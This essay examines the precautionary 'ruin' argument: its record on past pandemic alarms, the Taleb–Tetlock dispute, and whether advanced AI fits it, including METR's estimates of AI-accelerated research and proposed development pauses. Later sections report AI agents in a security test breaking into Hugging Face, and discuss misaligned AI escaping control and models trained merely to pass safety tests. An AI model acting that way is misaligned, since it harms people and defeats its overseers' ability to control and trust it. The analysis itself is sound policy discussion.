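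Outcome bias also rewards people who play risks down. John Patcai, a physician who had worked through the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, wrote on OUPblog that because catastrophes are rare, people who minimise danger usually end up looking brilliant. Those who warned get the blame for the worry and the expense.

### Testing a prediction and testing a rule

A prediction can be checked against what happened, but a decision rule, such as always wearing a seat belt, has to be judged over all the occasions it covers, including the many on which nothing happens. It is a good rule if following it does better overall than the alternatives. The note proposes a rule and contains no forecast of cases or deaths, so the pandemic was a single trial of that rule.

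Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo accepted this limit in July 2020. They called it a fallacy to assume that "a single predictive experiment can actually validate any theory", although one extreme event can refute a theory. By that standard, the pandemic refuted some experts' belief, based on SARS and MERS, that health services could manage any new coronavirus. It did not validate the ruin argument, because other ways of deciding, including ordinary cost-benefit analysis, could also have supported early travel limits.

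Taleb has applied the same standard to his own record. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, challenged him to be open about how well his strategies for hedging against market crashes had performed. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied that it was "highly unscientific" to support a general claim with a single track record, and compared the practice to the anecdotes of medical charlatans. They then appealed to track records themselves by asking why Tetlock's superforecasters weren't rich if they were so good. But their main point is correct, and it also applies to the note.

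### Ebola, Zika and mpox

Taleb and Bar-Yam had raised alarms before 2020, and Bar-Yam has helped to raise one since. Norman signed none of those described here.

In October 2014 Ebola was spreading in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. Taleb told Business Insider that people who thought Americans should worry more about cancer did not understand how a contagious disease multiplies. He wanted urgent action at the source, including travel restrictions, and said "this is the place to overreact". The same month Bar-Yam (2014), in *Stopping Ebola globally and in West Africa*, warned that without changes the one case in Dallas would become ten, then a hundred. Motherboard, a technology site, reported that Bar-Yam's models showed Ebola could in the worst case cause an extinction event.

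Bar-Yam's proposals were more moderate than that suggests. In *Response to CDC Director Frieden's opposition to a travel ban*, Bar-Yam (2014) argued for effective screening of travellers rather than an absolute ban. He suggested holding people for 21 days before departure if nobody could establish whether they had been exposed.

The Ebola patient in Dallas infected two nurses, according to Tufts Now's *Staving Off Ebola Panic* (2014), and neither nurse infected anyone else. West Africa reported about 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths. Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, had cited projections of up to 1.4 million infections by early 2015 if the disease went unchecked.

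The United States responded to Ebola by sending soldiers and hundreds of millions of dollars to West Africa, and from late October it monitored arriving travellers for 21 days. Bar-Yam (2016), in *How community response stopped Ebola*, gave most of the credit to local teams who went door to door in Liberia checking for fever. By his account, they started in mid-September, so Liberia's epidemic was already shrinking when he published his October warning, though Sierra Leone's was not. His main evidence is that cases fell once the checks began, and that a simulation in which half the population complied matched the decline. This shows that the checks could have been enough, but safer burials and more hospital beds arrived at around the same time and may also have reduced cases.

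Ebola was a serious threat that people contained, so the warnings were not a false alarm, whichever measure did the most to contain it. But the warnings don't lend much support to travel limits, since Bar-Yam himself considered travel limits secondary to screening within communities.

Zika, a virus spread by mosquitoes, led Bar-Yam to raise two different alarms. *DRAFT Zika virus community response* (Bar-Yam and Menapace, February 2016) called its spread through the tropics an urgent problem, because doctors suspected that infection in pregnancy caused microcephaly, an abnormally small head, in babies. The suspicion was correct, and the virus harmed thousands of children. The epidemic then faded, probably more because people had become immune than because of mosquito control.

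By November Bar-Yam suspected another cause. In *Is Zika the cause of microcephaly?*, Bar-Yam, Parens and Morales (2016) noted that Brazil had reported about twice as many Zika infections as Colombia, but Brazil had more than 2,000 confirmed cases of microcephaly while Colombia had 57 linked to Zika. They thought pyriproxyfen, a chemical that parts of Brazil added to drinking water to kill mosquito larvae, might explain the difference. Bar-Yam said that even without confirmation "the risk is too great to keep using the pesticide" (Medical Xpress, 2016). Researchers in the Brazilian city of Recife then compared 91 babies with microcephaly and 173 without. They found further evidence linking Zika to microcephaly and no association with the insecticide, according to CIDRAP's *Study bolsters Zika-microcephaly link, rules out others*.

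The alarm about the larvicide was false, and acting on it could have done harm. If officials had stopped using the chemical before they had a substitute, more mosquitoes would have survived to spread Zika. The alarm also fell outside the ruin argument, because a birth defect caused by a chemical in Brazilian water can't spread from person to person. Under Bar-Yam's own theory, people can weigh benefits and drawbacks for a risk like that.

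In June 2022 the World Health Network, a campaigning group that Bar-Yam helped found, declared mpox a pandemic when there were about 3,400 confirmed cases in 58 countries. The group warned that millions would die unless governments acted, but it asked mainly for public information, testing and contact tracing. WHO declared an emergency a month later and ended it in May 2023, having counted about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. Many gay and bisexual men, who were most at risk, did much to contain the outbreak by changing their behaviour or getting vaccinated, and others had become immune through infection. The warning of millions of deaths still looks greatly exaggerated, because this strain rarely killed and spread mostly through sexual contact.

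Bird flu is harder to count as an alarm. Bar-Yam's institute publicised his predator-prey model in 2006, during a closely watched outbreak of avian flu, but the institute was warning about travel and pandemics in general, not calling for action against a particular outbreak.

Counting the coronavirus, this makes five alarms, and only the one about the larvicide was plainly false. That is a better record than critics of precaution might expect, but a fair test would also include every outbreak the three did not warn about.

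### Swine flu

The best-known false alarm of recent decades came in April 2009, when WHO declared its first international emergency, over a new flu virus that had killed several dozen people in Mexico. *The Big One* (2026), a Mindplex essay by the futurist David Wood, reports that WHO estimated two to seven million people could die even if the disease was relatively mild. The official death count ended at about 18,000.

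Later estimates put swine flu deaths in the first year at about 150,000 to 575,000. Critics who said that swine flu had killed far fewer people than ordinary flu were comparing confirmed swine flu deaths with estimated deaths from ordinary flu. Swine flu's estimated toll was close to that of a normal flu season, though many more of the dead were young or middle-aged.

The response was expensive and sometimes absurd. Egypt slaughtered its pigs, and Britain and France were left with large stocks of unwanted drugs and vaccines. The *British Medical Journal* found that some of WHO's advisers had financial ties to drug companies, which earned $7 billion to $10 billion from the vaccines alone. Richard Schabas, a former chief medical officer of Ontario, called WHO the "World Hysteria Organization".

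On 3 March 2020 the American radio host Dennis Prager suggested the same name for WHO and mocked its warnings about the coronavirus. In May the science writer Matt Ridley recalled that Neil Ferguson had once predicted up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu and 200 million from bird flu. Tetlock asked in response whether exaggerating such risks wins attention in the short term but loses credibility in the long term. These examples show that commentators remembered 2009, but it is harder to establish that the memory changed what governments did.

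Swine flu isn't a clean test of the note's rule either, because WHO advised against travel restrictions in 2009, as it would in January 2020. The rule would have required them, since the virus was new, spread quickly and was of unknown severity. Governments mostly did not impose them, the virus reached nearly every country, and the death toll stayed near that of ordinary flu. Following the note would have meant drastic cuts in travel for fairly little benefit.

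### What a hit reveals

Suppose a selective alarm rule sounds for every outbreak that will become a pandemic and for one in ten of those that won't, while an indiscriminate rule sounds for every new contagious pathogen. Both rules were certain to sound in January 2020, so someone who had thought Norman and colleagues equally likely to be using either one should still think so.

We learn much more from an outbreak that dies out. If the alarm sounds for it, the odds become ten to one that the rule is indiscriminate, and if it stays silent, the rule must be the selective one. The ruin argument separates contagious threats from dangers such as car accidents, but a minister in January 2020 already knew that the virus was contagious and needed to know whether it would become a pandemic.

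An indiscriminate alarm may still be worth having. Suppose each alarm costs $50 billion, a little less than the cost of halving international tourism for a month, and a true alarm averts $2 trillion in losses. One true alarm would then cover its own cost and that of 39 false ones, so sounding the alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of a pandemic is above 2.5%. Between 2009 and 2024 WHO declared eight international emergencies, and one of them, the coronavirus, killed more than a million people. A $50 billion response to all eight would have cost $400 billion in total, a fifth of the losses that one true alarm is assumed to avert.

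The result depends heavily on the response being cheap. If responding to each alarm costs $500 billion, the rule breaks even at only three false alarms per true one. The calculation also assumes that people respond to the fortieth alarm as readily as to the first. If each false alarm makes the next response 5% less effective, a true alarm pays only if no more than 16 false ones came before it.

Taleb and colleagues reject the term "false positive" for risks of this kind, saying it suits medicine but not insurance. They have a point, since a homeowner whose house doesn't burn down hasn't wasted the premium. But homeowners also compare premiums and stop buying insurance when the price is too high.

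### Tetlock's objection

A rule that accepts many false alarms is easy to exploit. In May 2020 Tetlock wrote on Twitter that "clever rent-seekers", people who profit from blocking competitors, can easily invent tail-risk scenarios to stop an innovation. He proposed making both sides forecast near-term events that bear on the dispute and stake their credibility on the results. Tetlock and colleagues later argued that a strong precautionary principle gives a veto to anyone with a frightening enough story, and mentioned genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They asked how improbable such a story has to be before even Taleb's side dismisses it.

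They also argued that anyone who decides when to sound an alarm is making a judgement about probability, even without admitting it. They illustrated the choice with a hypothetical skilled forecaster. To catch 50% of real threats, this forecaster has to accept false alarms for 16% of harmless ones. Catching 84% means false alarms for 50%, and catching 99% means false alarms for 90%. Applying the costs used above gives the net gain per pandemic, after paying for every alarm:

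| Policy | If 1 outbreak in 40 becomes a pandemic | If 1 outbreak in 10 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sound the alarm every time | $0 | $1,500 billion |
| Catch 99% of pandemics | $176 billion | $1,526 billion |
| Catch 84% | $663 billion | $1,413 billion |
| Catch 50% | $663 billion | $903 billion |

Being selective is worth hundreds of billions of dollars if pandemics are rare, but if they are common, it is best to sound the alarm nearly every time. A government can't choose between these policies without some idea of how common pandemics are, so Tetlock and colleagues are right that it can't avoid judging the probability. But their forecaster may be unrealistically good. They based its figures on questions where the event had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, and they concede that training probably helps less as events become rarer.

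The table also treats every pandemic as a $2 trillion loss, which is the kind of simplification that Taleb objects to. A yes-or-no forecast gives only P(K), the chance that losses exceed some threshold K. Taleb and colleagues care about G(K), the expected loss from everything beyond the threshold:

G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is the loss if every event stopped exactly at the threshold, and the second adds the damage beyond it. For a power law with a tail exponent α above 1, the two terms sum to K × P(K) × α/(α − 1).

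Suppose two diseases each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, so that K × P(K) is 10,000 deaths. The expected toll from outcomes beyond that threshold is 15,000 deaths if α is 3, and 110,000 if α is 1.1. A forecaster could get the 1% right for both diseases and miss this sevenfold difference. Cirillo and Taleb's α for pandemics was below 1.1.

So Taleb is right that we can learn little about the size of the worst losses from someone's skill at yes-or-no questions. But Tetlock's worry about invented risks remains, because a lobbyist can make up the size of a loss even more easily than its probability. Limiting the rule to threats that can spread through a whole system excludes a great deal, but somebody still has to judge whether a claim about such a threat is believable.

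Tetlock's remedy has a weakness, because an epidemic grows while people wait to see who was right. The superforecasters also did badly in February 2020 on the kind of short-term question he recommends. Forecasts would be most useful if officials restricted travel first and used the results to decide whether to keep the restrictions. In late January, for example, they could have asked both sides whether, within three weeks, a country outside China would find cases with no known link to travel. Anyone who had relied on border checks would have had to explain the answer by mid-February.

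### What would count against the rule

Taleb and colleagues note that a forecast can't fairly be judged on its accuracy if it changes people's behaviour. They are scathing about anyone who sees a town board up its windows before a hurricane and then says the storm wasn't so bad. But an investigator can still check the houses that nobody boarded up, and the same applies to outbreaks. If a disease stays minor even in places that ignored the warning, the alarm was false. People in Recife had gone on using the larvicide, so researchers could look for its effects, and that alarm failed the test.

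Several findings should lower confidence in the note's rule. One would be a long series of alarms in which the false ones outnumbered the correct ones by more than the break-even ratio. Another would be a real pandemic in which places that acted early did no better than similar places that waited. Confidence should also fall if early restrictions regularly caused about as much damage as the outbreaks they were meant to stop, or if false alarms left people unwilling to respond to a true one.

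Taleb and colleagues might not accept the first of these. They wrote in 2020 that estimates of an alarm system's correct and false alarms are misleading when the tail is very fat. This is a fair warning about the benefit of true alarms, which depends mostly on the few worst pandemics and can't be measured from a short record. It is less convincing about the frequency of false alarms, because an outbreak either passes a fixed number of deaths or doesn't, and they say in the same paper that such frequencies can be estimated even when averages can't.

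No record could settle the claim about human extinction. If people ignored the rule and humanity died out, nobody would be left to record it, so people can study only the cases that humanity survived.

The rest of the rule can be tested if its supporters publish in advance the conditions that set off an alarm, the measures it calls for and the findings that would end it, then log every outbreak that meets the conditions. The test would still be slow. WHO declares about one international emergency every two years, so if the rule allows 39 false alarms for each correct one, counting alarms alone could take nearly 80 years to show that it was wrong. Evidence about what the restrictions cost and whether they worked would arrive much sooner.

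## Is AI the kind of hazard the argument was made for?

The ruin argument requires a danger that can both spread everywhere and end in ruin, and the coronavirus plausibly met only the first condition. Some AI researchers think advanced AI could meet both, because they expect that an AI system much more capable than people would kill everyone if nobody could control it. Nothing like that has happened, so their estimates of its probability rest on argument.

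### What people have taken from the comparison

Early in the pandemic, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Axios, in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, that Covid-19 was not a plausible existential threat, but that engineered pandemics and out-of-control AI were. In his book *The Precipice*, his personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe within a century were one in 10,000 for natural pandemics and one in ten for AI.

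The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna focused more on how institutions had behaved. Many of her colleagues hoped that AI would advance gradually, so that people could learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna (2020) pointed out that governments had all three advantages before Covid-19 and mostly wasted them. SARS had given them experience, and China's epidemic had given Western countries at least a month's notice, yet people were still calling the virus "overblown" in March. She concluded that gradual progress in AI would not be safe by default.

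Her evidence is fair for Britain and Italy, but Taiwan, Vietnam and Mongolia had the same warning and acted on it. A later commenter on her post also saw some improvement with practice, since governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. The comparison is a reason to worry about slow institutions whatever the danger is, but it isn't evidence about whether AI could cause ruin.

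The best-known comparison of AI to Covid-19 was mainly about jobs. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, told readers to think back to February 2020 and wrote that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid-19. Shumer, who runs an AI company, no longer did his job's technical work and expected the same to happen within a few years to lawyers, accountants and others who work at a screen. He advised readers to save money, avoid new debt and spend an hour a day using AI. He therefore wanted them to increase their exposure to the hazard, the opposite of what Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb had asked people to do.

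Shumer's critics therefore mostly answered a claim about work. John Coogan, who co-hosts a technology show, objected in *AI Is Not Covid* that infections follow a logistic curve, which levels off when a virus runs out of people to infect. He wrote that AI has far more room to grow, but that its effects will arrive unevenly and leave time to adjust, because patients, for example, still want a human surgeon. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, the blogger Pedro Pavón argued that Covid-19 spread regardless of human institutions, while markets, regulation and slow purchasing decisions hold back AI's effects. But institutions did make a difference to the pandemic, given the gap between New Zealand's death rate and Italy's. And customers' purchasing decisions don't slow down what an AI company does with its own models before it releases them.

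Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who work on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, disliked the comparison with the coronavirus. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) wrote that opening with a disease that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators into restricting a useful technology. They wanted tax credits for AI training and laws protecting people's right to use AI. Their point that AI is useful also matters for the ruin argument, because catching the coronavirus benefited nobody.

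David Wood, the futurist who wrote about swine flu in Mindplex, comes closest to applying the ruin argument to AI. He separates harm, which falls within the usual range of human misfortune, from ruin, which lies far outside it. Where ruin is possible, he would let people go ahead only with countermeasures ready. He also answers the point about levelling off by arguing that when one technology reaches its limits, another often takes over and growth resumes, and that a virus can do something similar by mutating.

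David Wood means something milder by ruin than the January note does. His example is the plague of 1665, which killed about a quarter of London's population, though the city recovered. He also accepts that the boundary between harm and ruin is fuzzy, and that where people draw it should depend on whether they think the chance of disaster is one in a billion or one in ten. Norman and colleagues wanted a rule that overrides this weighing of probabilities. Wood's version is easier to defend, but applying it to AI requires some estimate of the probability of disaster.

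### The two hazards compared

| Feature | Coronavirus, January 2020 | Advanced AI, December 2026 | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread by multiplication | Each case led to two or three more | AI speeds up the research that improves AI | Virus |
| Reach across the whole system | Every connected country was exposed | People use AI almost everywhere, but a few companies build the strongest models | Similar |
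| Irreversibility | Nobody could recall the virus, but humanity would recover | Nobody could undo a lasting loss of control | AI, if control can be lost |
| Record of similar events | Dozens of large epidemics | Small incidents only | Virus |
| Known mechanism | Well understood for illness, missing for extinction | A chain of arguments leading to extinction | Neither |
| Growth that people can measure early | Cases and deaths | Test scores, which do not measure danger | Virus |
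| Uncertainty that makes things worse | Yes for early growth, no for the fatality rate | Yes for growth, but it raises possible benefits too | Virus |

AI has two rough equivalents of contagion. The simpler one is that software can be copied, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can draw other agents into what they are doing. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together. But an agent can't spread as freely as a virus, because it has to run on a computer that somebody owns.

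The second equivalent is AI that helps to build better AI. Suppose one doubling of capability takes six months, and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. If k is 1, every doubling takes six months. If k is 0.8, the tenth doubling takes less than a month, and if k is 1.2, it takes two and a half years. A k of 1 is a tipping point, as an R0 of 1 is for an epidemic. k falls as better AI does more of the research, but rises as researchers use up the easiest improvements. Nobody has measured k well, and a shortage of chips could raise it at any time.

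AI fits the argument much better than the virus did on irreversibility. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, that if companies build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Norman and colleagues needed repeated exposures to reach that conclusion for pandemics, whereas Bensinger and colleagues think the first exposure to superintelligence would probably be enough.

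The burden of proof is also easier to assign for AI than for the virus, which nobody had proposed. A company that trains a more powerful model is proposing something new, and Taleb and colleagues wrote their rule for that case.

The historical record is a better guide to pandemics than to AI, though by less than it first appears. Cirillo and Taleb could fit a curve to 72 past epidemics, but none of those came close to causing human extinction. There is no such curve for AI. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are a little like small outbreaks, but Krakovna warned that lessons from weaker AI may not carry over to general AI, just as lessons from SARS did not fully carry over to a virus that spread without symptoms.

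The case that AI could be catastrophic rests on a sequence of claims, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. Someone who gives each of these four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 41% chance of catastrophe. At 50% each, the chance is 6%, and at 30% it is under 1%. Reasonable people can differ that much about each claim, so their estimates of catastrophe can differ about fiftyfold.

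Norman and colleagues claimed that nearly all uncertainty about an outbreak makes it worse. The arithmetic of growth is similar for AI. METR thinks one leading company may be improving its models at between 1.3 and 3 times its earlier pace. If a year at the earlier pace multiplied some underlying measure of capability by 10, a year at 1.3 times that pace would multiply it by 20, and a year at 3 times by 1,000. The average of those is 510, while the midpoint pace of 2.15 gives 141. Uncertainty about the pace therefore raises the expected harm, but it also raises the expected gains, because faster growth could bring medicines and other benefits sooner. The case for precaution also depends on the claim that the harm could be final, and the evidence for that claim is the chain of four steps.

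### Rising capability and case counts

The 1.3 to 3 range comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

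The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models are less tuned to the tests. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it.

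Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that AI must be making individual researchers far more than twice as productive. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, she reasoned, so if only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she settled on about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally reported. She thought that if faster research keeps producing AI that speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence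 within a year.

Her calculation shows how large the effect on research could already be, but it starts from the estimate of 2. If the figure were instead 1.1, the low end of METR's alternative analyses, there would be hardly any acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered the central finding significant despite such doubts, and noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

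Outsiders have only a partial view of AI progress, much as they had of the epidemic in January 2020. Confirmed cases understated the epidemic because most infections went unnoticed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observed that somebody who looks only at released AI models can argue that ability jumped once and the pace did not change lastingly. The acceleration becomes clear only when the models that Anthropic keeps for internal use are included (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The Imperial College team could infer the undetected infections in Wuhan from a few travellers who fell ill abroad, but outsiders need Anthropic's permission to learn about its internal models.

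The parallel is weaker here because infection counts tracked harm more directly than AI test scores do. Every infection was a small harm and a possible cause of more, and multiplying infections by a fatality rate gave the number of deaths, whereas a model harms nobody by scoring higher on a test. The danger depends on what the model can do, whether it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and whether the developers would notice if it did. Ferguson's team could estimate the fatality rate within weeks by testing everybody on a few evacuation flights, but no known test gives a comparable estimate for AI. Companies report results on tests of how well their models behave, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass them, as Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thought the risk was hard to bound with confidence even over a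 few months.

Capability is therefore a proxy for AI risk. Like the growth of air travel before 2020, it raises the size of a possible disaster without causing one. But it may be the most important proxy at present. In August 2026 Anthropic rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on safeguards or on training the models to behave well, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

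If limited capability is the main protection, rapid progress weakens it. The judgement applied to models as of mid-July. If progress has doubled in speed, the nearly five months since then have brought as much improvement as more than nine months would have before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, in which case a smooth curve of test scores would give little warning.

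METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), similarly distinguishes between the present danger and how it is changing. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, and Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. Health officials in January 2020 could also truthfully call the current risk to individuals low while infections were doubling every week. But they knew roughly how infections turned into deaths, whereas nobody knows how much more capability would make an AI catastrophe likely, or whether any amount would.

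### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to support a probability. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which they regarded as little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

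Published estimates of the risk vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, on another occasion, a risk of more than 50%. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped run, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups barely moved closer after months of debate.

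A good record on other questions doesn't show who is right, because the usual scoring hardly penalises mistakes about rare events. Forecasters lose points according to the square of their error, so a forecaster could overstate every remote danger tenfold and still finish near the top. Giving 1% to events that happen once in 1,000 times adds an average of 0.00008 points a question to the loss. Giving 60% to events that happen half the time adds 0.01, over 100 times as much, although the error is far smaller in proportion.

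In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments gather better evidence and make society more resilient to many kinds of failure, since both make sense whichever forecast is right. They opposed measures that would keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they thought such measures could make society more fragile.

Taleb and colleagues can reply that people who can't estimate a risk of ruin should be more careful, not less. Their standard would require developers to produce evidence of no harm. David Wood cites the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, which says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing measures against irreversible damage. But this applies only to "cost-effective" measures, so someone still has to compare costs with benefits.

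The reply must also address invented dangers. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the earth, physicists could answer that cosmic rays with greater energy had been striking the planet for billions of years without harming it. Taleb and colleagues use the same kind of evidence when they treat some risks as practically zero. There is no such natural experiment for superintelligent AI, so nobody can dismiss or confirm the danger that way. The case for taking it more seriously than the collider rests on the arguments for the danger and on their acceptance by many of the people building the technology.

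A government may only need to know whether the probability of extinction is above a threshold, not its exact value. Suppose a measure costs $1 trillion and cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, the measure is worthwhile whenever that chance is above one in 800, or 0.125%. The median specialist and the median superforecaster should then both support it, even though their estimates differ eightfold. If the measure cuts the risk by only a hundredth, the threshold rises to 1.25%, and only the one with the higher estimate should support it.

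This answers part of the objection. The decision still holds if the superforecasters' 0.38% is three times too high, but not if it is 30 times too high, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody can rule out the larger error. Better evidence could do so, and Cotra wants companies to publish what they know about the risk from their models, because outsiders can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on private judgement.

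## Would early precaution on AI work as it did against the virus?

Taiwan could protect its people from the virus by controlling its own border, whatever other countries did. Border controls would not protect anyone from a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything) that had escaped human control, so a company or country that slows its AI development alone gains much less safety than Taiwan did.

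Early action in 2020 also worked best where it required little sacrifice at first, governments used the time it gained, they could tell when to stop, and the public cooperated. AI policy meets some of these conditions better than others.

### Slowing down alone

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No security incident had prompted the delay, and the company was willing to wait longer if necessary.

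The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

Six weeks spent making a model harder to steal could be worthwhile even if AI progress hardly slowed, so days of delay are an incomplete measure of a pause's value. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

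Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, while Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones:

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
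|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

A two-week wait achieves more than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Its effect is still limited because, during each wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates come from versions of the same forecasting model, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

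In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his proposed wait would gain a few months. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to 85 km/h when the driver needed to stop.

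A longer pause by the leading developer could do more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between a leader and a follower six months behind. In its main case, racing ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader pauses alone and works on safety, the figure falls to 29%, but the follower overtakes after 12 months. If both pause for two years, it falls to 6.7%. These percentages depend on assumed hazards, so they are little evidence of the real risk. The results still give some reason to think a leader's pause can help if it is long and the leader uses it well. Italy's flight ban achieved little because the government did so little else for weeks.

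No developer has volunteered to pause for that long. One of StanislavKrym's readers explained why Amodei might refuse. If he thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, he would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But the head of every AI company can believe this about their own company, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

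### Slowing down together

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September 1,386 people had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

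The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, without committing anybody to do so. Developing that ability is like building a testing and tracing system before an outbreak, which Britain had failed to do on a large enough scale by February 2020. Because it costs little compared with a pause and keeps a choice open, it is the easiest of the 2026 proposals to justify by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even for somebody who thinks catastrophe unlikely.

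Company leaders have since asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Congress had passed no new law.

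David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to their own advantage. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of complying, while businesses that make many small, specialised models can't. This is a reasonable objection to requiring audits of every model, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which applies only to models much more capable than existing ones and would mostly slow the leaders. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. A law would have to cover small models to address that danger, which would impose the costs Sacks described.

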